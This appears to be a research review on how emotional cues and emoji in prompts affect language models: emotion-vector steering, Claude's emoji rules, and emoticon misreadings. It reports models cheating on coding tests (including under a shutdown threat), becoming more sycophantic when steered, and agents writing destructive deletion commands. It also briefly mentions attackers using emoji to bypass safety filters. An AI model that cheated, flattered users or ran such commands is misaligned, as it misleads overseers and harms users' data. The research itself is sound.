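The effect of "calm" on cheating may not carry over to other models either. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, another LessWrong post, tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in a coding scenario where it had already failed seven times and faced a threat of shutdown. Steering the model towards "calm" and "confident" together raised its rate of cheating from 26% to 44%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to 4%. This is the opposite of what happened in Claude. However, the increase can't be attributed to "calm" alone, since a more confident model might cheat with less hesitation, and one scenario on one small model is limited evidence.

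The vectors' names may also be misleading. Anthropic derived its "desperate" vector from stories about desperate characters, but *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* argues that in a coding task the vector might reflect something with no close human equivalent, such as conflicting requirements that leave the model few acceptable ways to continue. If so, a user who sounds desperate may not have the same effect as a task with no honest solution.

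### Whether an ordinary cue activates the vectors

Good evidence supports the first part of the believers' argument. Anthropic's researchers tested two versions of a message from someone planning a party for their tenth wedding anniversary. The versions differed only in whether things had been "really hard" or "really good" lately. Just before the model replied, the "happy" vector was clearly more active in the "good" version, even though a description of the party separated that word from the reply. So one emotional word can change the model's internal activity many tokens later.

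However, the emotion the model represents just before it replies is often not the user's. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion, such as one from a person who was fired after fifteen years and one from a user who calls the last answer useless. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of each message and again just before the reply. The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The readings just before the reply correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than the readings at the end of the message did (0.59). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in every case.

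This makes a cue's effect hard to guess from its wording. "I'm so upset right now" probably makes "sad" more active while the model reads the message, but "loving" may matter more by the time it starts to answer. "Loving" is one of the vectors that increased sycophancy, so this could be how a sad message produces a more agreeable reply. An insult might lead to "calm" instead of "angry". In the anniversary message and most of these eight, the emotion is also part of what the user wants to discuss. An emotional sentence unrelated to the question may have less effect.

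Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or next few words, rather than a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent the widow's emotions, and afterwards they may return to the emotion relevant to Claude's own part in the conversation. The model can still look back at earlier tokens, so an encouraging sentence remains available to it. But these findings don't suggest that "I believe in you" at the start of a two-hour coding job puts the model in a good mood for the rest of it. Tests that fail along the way may have a much larger effect.

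### Whether a sentence is as strong as steering

Even if a cue activates the right vector, it may do so too weakly to affect the model's answers. In the preference experiment, Anthropic's researchers used a steering strength of 0.5, meaning they added a vector half as large as the model's typical activity at that layer. That is a large disturbance, and a few polite words may not produce anything similar.

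Researchers usually choose a steering strength that produces a clear effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests whether emotion shifts models' judgements and choices, describes tuning the strength to balance the effect of steering against the quality of the text. This suits studies of what a vector can do, but the results give little evidence about the effect of a sentence in a user's prompt.

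Words in a prompt are sometimes as powerful as steering. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers wrote short descriptions of everyday events without emotion words and tried to make the model respond to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. On new events, a plain instruction such as "Always reply in anger" worked 99% of the time and steering worked 91% of the time. The researchers also traced the emotional tone to small groups of components inside the model, which they call emotion circuits. Adjusting these directly worked 99.65% of the time, while switching off randomly chosen components had very little effect on the model's internal emotion readings.

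These results show that written instructions can control emotional tone at least as well as steering. But an order to reply in anger is much more direct than a remark that the user is angry. The experiment also measured only whether the reply conveyed the intended emotion, and included no questions with correct answers.

The second model in the study, Qwen2.5 7B, also shows that a vector can fail to produce an emotion that a prompt produces readily. Steering towards happiness or surprise worked more than 92% of the time, but steering towards each of the four negative emotions worked less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist negative emotion. But the model readily expressed those emotions when prompted to, so the vectors or the steering settings may also have been a poor fit for Qwen.

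### Whether steering changes accuracy

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant work for the claim that emotional cues improve answers, because it tests whether a model solves problems correctly rather than its preferences, cheating or flattery. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B while it worked on logic puzzles, programming and mathematics, and left the prompts unchanged.

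They described emotion on three scales from −10 to +10, rather than using a separate vector for each named emotion: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control a person would feel). To find these inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that rewrites the model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran the same tasks with different emotional labels, kept the features that changed most consistently, and used them to steer the model.

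Performance was usually best at moderate settings and worse at the extremes. The table gives the best setting on each scale and the relative gain over neutral, first for single problems and then for an agent that plans and carries out several steps.

| Scale | Best for single problems | Gain | Best for the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | mildly positive | 3.4% | −3 | 16.0% |
| Arousal | +3 | 4.7% | +3 | 16.7% |
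| Dominance | depends on difficulty | up to 14.5% | +3 | 28.0% |

This is the best evidence here that emotional patterns inside a model can affect whether its answers are right. The researchers also tested randomly chosen features on the logic puzzles. When they varied valence with the original features, scores varied over a range equal to 34.1% of the average score. With random features the range was 3.4%, so an arbitrary disturbance did not have the same effect.

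The gains are less convincing. Like EmotionPrompt's "max" rows, they are the best of several results. Some of the differences may also come from answers the model didn't finish, because it produced a readable answer within the length limit 33.1% more often with positive valence than with negative. Random features are also a weak control. Features for formality or wordiness would be a harder test, since they could also change how a model works through a problem, and positive valence did make the model's open-ended writing wordier.

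*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) adds a second kind of control to random vectors, in models that process both images and text. These control vectors are the same length as the emotion vectors but at right angles to them. In all three main models, the real emotion vectors made the matching emotion more probable in the model's answer and the other five less probable on average. This supports the idea that such vectors are specific to particular emotions, but naming an emotion in a picture is a very different task from solving a mathematics problem.

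Sun's team found that the agent did best with mildly negative valence, while single problems went best with mildly positive valence, so their results don't favour encouragement in particular either. A user who knew exactly which sentence moved which scale would still need to know which kind of task they had.

### Testing the whole argument at once

Some experiments add an emotional sentence to the prompt and count correct answers, without examining what happens inside the model. Zhao and colleagues did this with models of a similar kind, and accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. They note that the causes of such effects remain underexplored. Their result is compatible with the steering experiments if an ordinary sentence changes the internal patterns only slightly, or if its good and bad effects cancel out.

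Researchers could test this by studying the cue and the vector in the same experiment. They would first measure how much a plea such as "my career depends on this" changes the activation of the "desperate" vector while the model works. They would then give the model a neutral prompt and steer it along that vector by the same amount. Finally, they would send the plea but hold the vector's activation at its level under the neutral prompt.

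Suppose the model cheats on 10% of coding tasks with a neutral prompt and 16% with the plea. If steering the model by the measured amount on the neutral prompt raises the rate to about 15%, and holding the vector down brings the rate with the plea back to 11%, the vector explains most of the effect. If the rate stays at 16% with the vector held down, the plea works in some other way. The researchers could run the same comparison for correct answers, preferably on long coding jobs, where repeated failure changes the "desperate" vector most and where programmers say encouragement helps.

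## What a heart emoji in a prompt does

Controlled tests of how a single emoji in a prompt affects reasoning, length or tone are hard to find and may not exist. Related evidence suggests that a heart could signal the style of reply the user wants, act as an emotional cue, or be noise that the model occasionally misinterprets.

### How the model receives the symbol

The model receives a heart emoji as numbers, not as a picture. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains several hearts, and the familiar red one is two characters in a row. The first, U+2764, is a heart that can also appear as plain black text. The second, U+FE0F, is an invisible "variation selector" that makes the heart display in colour.

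UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, turns each of these characters into three bytes. In binary, 2764 is 0010 0111 0110 0100. UTF-8 splits these sixteen digits into groups of four, six and six, and puts the fixed markers 1110, 10 and 10 in front of them. This gives 11100010 10011101 10100100, or E2 9D A4 in hexadecimal. The selector becomes EF B8 8F in the same way, so the red heart takes six bytes.

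| What the user types | Unicode characters | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| ❤️ (red heart) | U+2764, U+FE0F | E2 9D A4 EF B8 8F |
| ♥ (plain heart, as on playing cards) | U+2665 | E2 99 A5 |
| 💔 (broken heart) | U+1F494 | F0 9F 92 94 |
| <3 (typed heart) | U+003C, U+0033 | 3C 33 |

A tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, often starts from bytes and joins the sequences that were common in a large sample of text. A popular emoji may become one token, while a rarer one remains split into several. The red heart could take one to six tokens in such a tokenizer. A model can learn what it means either way, just as it learns words that span several tokens.

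The red heart (❤️) and the plain heart (♥) are different inputs, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. Anthropic published a list of tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that includes ♥, so the plain heart is apparently a single token for that model. The list doesn't show how the tokenizer splits ❤️.

### The rule about emoji in Claude's system prompts

A heart in a prompt could change the style of the reply from some versions of Claude. In its system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, Anthropic instructed Claude to use no emoji unless the person asked for them or the person's last message contained one, and to use them sparingly even then. Anthropic kept this rule in the Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April 2026.

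Under this rule, a model may use an emoji in its reply to a jacket buyer who ends the question with ❤️, but should not if the buyer only writes "thank you so much". The permission lasts for one reply because it depends on the message immediately before. A bus emoji would have the same effect as a heart, so affection is irrelevant. The rule covers only emoji in the reply and would not make the sum more accurate or the explanation longer.

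The rule is missing from several newer prompts. It does not appear in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated 9 June, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 24 July, or in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September. (Anthropic translates the pages around the prompts, but the prompts themselves are in English.)

These models may still have instructions about emoji. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from its published prompt, its reply described further blocks of instructions that follow the published part and vary with the features in use. A model's account of its own instructions may be wrong, but this one included detailed rules for ending conversations, which are not on the published page. Anthropic may also have trained the newer models to handle emoji sensibly without a rule.

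In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic also tells the model to leave out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because headings and bullet points can feel too formal there. If a heart makes a request look like a friendly chat, the reply might lose its bullet points. Most of the model judges that Soumik tested favoured formatted answers, so a heart could lower an answer's rating without changing its content. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

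All of these rules come from the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. Anthropic states that the published prompts do not apply to the API (the programming interface), so a researcher who adds a heart to a prompt there will not trigger the old emoji rule unless they paste in the rule themselves. Willison points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the system prompt for Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so programmers can't look up whether an emoji rule applies to them.

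Even without a rule telling it to, a model might reply more warmly to a heart, because people often do so in the text it learned from. That is a reasonable guess about tone, but not a reason to expect better work.

### Hearts and the "loving" vector

People who think a heart works as an emotional cue can cite Anthropic's study of emotion vectors, in which the plain heart is among the tokens that the "loving" vector most strongly promotes.

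Anthropic's researchers found this by looking at the last step of the model's calculation, where the model combines its internal activity with a large table of numbers to score every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a higher probability. They applied this table directly to each emotion vector to see which tokens it would raise or lower. The five tokens that the "loving" vector raised most were "treas", "loved", ♥, "treasure" and "loving". Those it lowered most included "supposedly" and "allegedly".

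Raising one token's score by s while another's stays the same multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^s. Suppose the odds of a heart rather than a full stop at the end of a reply are 1 to 100. If the vector adds 2 to the heart's score and nothing to the full stop's, the odds become about 7.4 to 100. The model is much more likely to write a heart than before, but it will still usually write the full stop.

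All of this concerns hearts that the model writes. A heart in the user's message is part of the input and passes through many layers before it can affect the reply, and the list of favoured tokens doesn't measure that effect. Even if some internal state makes a model more likely to write hearts, reading a heart won't necessarily produce that state.

A heart could plausibly activate the vector. When Anthropic's researchers ran a large collection of documents through the model, each vector was most active on text that illustrated its emotion. Hearts mostly appear in affectionate text, so the model has had many chances to associate them with affection.

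Testing whether a heart emoji activates the "loving" vector would require comparing the same message with and without the heart, because the vector is already active before many replies. Anthropic measured it just before the model answered twelve people in emotional situations, including someone with an eviction notice and someone whose home was being broken into, and it was active in all twelve cases. A high reading after "Thanks ❤️" would therefore show very little about the heart's effect unless the reading after "Thanks" was clearly lower.

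Steering with "loving" made the model more sycophantic. If a heart has a weak version of the same effect, the user should expect slightly more agreement rather than better arithmetic. Even a clear difference in the answers would therefore not be evidence that hearts improve them.

### When a model reads an emoticon as code

Symbols that express feeling can also cause misunderstandings. In *False Friends in the Shell*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests for computer code that contained emoticons, which are made of ordinary punctuation and letters. Many of these characters also have a meaning in programming. In the paper's opening example, a user asked an agent to create a folder called tmp and later told it to delete the folder, adding a tilde (~) for a relaxed tone. On Unix systems, a tilde stands for the user's home folder. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a command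 to delete everything in the home folder.

The researchers built their test as follows:

1. They took about 62,000 emoticons from a public collection and kept 20,522 that share symbols with four programming languages.
2. They designed 21 kinds of task, such as deleting files or changing a database, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write realistic requests with a gap at the end for the emoticon.
3. They filled the gaps with suitable emoticons, which produced 3,757 test cases.
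4. They sent each case five times to six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and compared the code with a reference answer.

On average, 38.6% of the answers did something different from the reference, with rates from 34.2% for Claude to 43.8% for GLM-4.6. Over 90% of those wrong answers were valid code that would run without an error message, which Jiang and colleagues call silent failures. A model used as a judge classified about half of the silent failures as ones that would do extra damage, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. In one case, the user asked to remove ".cache_temp" and added the cheerful face *(★ω★). GPT-4.1 mini attached the asterisk to the file name. An asterisk in such a command matches any text, so the command would also delete every other file whose name begins with ".cache_temp".

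The models asked what the user meant in only 0.4% of all answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 80% of those. The rate was probably low in part because the researchers told the models to reply with minimal code and no extra text.

But the 38.6% figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Jiang and colleagues chose emoticons that look like code, and they encouraged the model writing the requests to leave out the object of the command, so the emoticon sat where a file name would normally go. They report no results for the same requests without an emoticon, and they counted any answer that worked differently from the reference as confusion, so the figure must include some ordinary mistakes.

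To try to prevent the confusion, Jiang and colleagues added a warning to a sample of 210 prompts that the user often writes emoticons and that the model should not treat them as code. The rate fell by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points in four models and rose by 2.4 in Claude and 3.6 in GLM. Perhaps the models couldn't use the warning, as the researchers believe, but many of the failures may also have had little to do with the emoticons.

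A red heart is safer than a typed face in this respect because emoji have their own encodings, so ❤️ can't be mistaken for an asterisk or a tilde. A model could still take it for a file name, since most systems allow emoji in file names and some people use them. Given "Delete draft.txt ❤️", the model might then write a command to delete both draft.txt and a file named ❤️, which probably doesn't exist.

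The typed heart, "<3", is riskier because it means "less than three" in most programming languages. Someone who writes "delete the products that are low in stock <3" to a database agent may have unknowingly asked it to delete every product with fewer than three items left. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a model might well act on that reading without checking.

They also mention earlier studies in which attackers used emoji to get around safety filters or to mislead programs that classify a text's sentiment. Those studies show that emoji can affect a model's behaviour, but the attackers chose and placed the symbols to cause failures, which is very different from adding a heart after "thank you".

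### The multiplication comparison

*Emotion Prompts Don’t Help. Reasoning Does*, which S. Anand published online without a date, is the closest thing to a direct test. Anand gave 40 models ten multiplication problems each, first in a normal wording and then in ten others. The emotional version was a panicked message of nearly 50 words that included a face in a cold sweat (😰) and ended with folded hands and a broken heart (🙏💔).

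The table gives the results for some of the wordings, out of 400 answers each.

| Wording | Right only with this wording | Right only with the normal wording | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, with emoji | 7 | 21 | −3.5 |
| Shaming | 7 | 20 | −3.25 |
| Praise | 13 | 22 | −2.25 |
| Polite | 11 | 20 | −2.25 |
| "Think step by step" | 31 | 17 | +3.5 |

The emotional prompt did worst, and Anand gives a p-value of 1.2%, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large about once in 80 tries. But there were ten wordings, and no result would be significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The calculation also treats all 400 answers as independent, although the models answered the same few problems and some models are closely related.

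The comparison can't isolate the effect of the emoji, because the emotional version differs from the normal one in three emoji and dozens of words, including claims that the user's hands are shaking and that their life depends on the answer. The shaming version, which compares the model unfavourably with a five-year-old, contains no emoji and did almost as badly. All nine wordings other than "Think step by step" lowered accuracy a little. A broken heart emoji also has quite a different meaning from a red one.

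Anand found that no wording beat the normal one on numbers of up to three digits, and that hardly any answers were right on numbers of eight digits or more, so only problems with numbers of four to seven digits could show a real improvement. The models Anand names, such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o mini, are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

The comparison fits the larger experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which emotional sentences rarely changed accuracy much. A single heart carries less information than a sentence, so its average effect on accuracy is probably even smaller. It may still change some individual answers, since even an extra space did so in Salinas and Morstatter's experiments. A single better reply after adding a heart is therefore very weak evidence that hearts improve answers.

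### A test of the heart alone

The smallest adequate test would use the same requests with four different endings:

- **Heart:** ❤️
- **Neutral symbol:** ☎️, which also consists of a three-byte character and the same variation selector.
- **Word:** "love", as at the end of a letter.
- **Nothing.**

Researchers would run each version with and without a system prompt, for eight conditions in total. For Claude, the Opus 4.7 prompt is the obvious choice because it contains the emoji rule. Another run with only that sentence deleted would show whether the rule causes any change. Researchers should also check that the heart and the telephone take the same number of tokens in each model, because a tokenizer may split them differently even though both are six bytes long.

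The explanations predict different patterns, compared with the version that has no ending:

| If the heart acts as | Heart | Telephone | "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a style signal under the emoji rule | more emoji in replies | more emoji in replies | no change |
| an emotional cue | warmer or more agreeable replies | no change | warmer or more agreeable replies |
| noise | a few changed answers, in no consistent direction | the same | the same |

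More than one of these could be true. For example, with the system prompt, a heart might lead to more emoji and a warmer tone, while the telephone led only to more emoji. Running the version without an ending twice would show how many answers change by chance.

The requests should include questions with a known answer and a wrong guess from the user, to measure accuracy and agreement, and open-ended requests, to measure length and tone. Before anyone scores the replies, the researchers should hide the user's message, count the emoji in each reply and then remove them. Otherwise, a judge's preference for emoji could make it look as if the heart had improved the writing.

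By Miller's formula, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about 2,350 questions if a heart changes the result on 3% of them. For length, a similar formula applies:

n ≈ 7.84 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the difference in average length that the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between two replies to the same request. If σ is 60 words and δ is 5 words, they need about 1,130 requests.

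Asking six models 2,350 questions in eight conditions would produce 112,800 answers. Jiang and colleagues collected almost exactly that many for about $500. They asked for short commands, so testing the heart emoji with full replies would cost more, but a university laboratory could probably still afford it.
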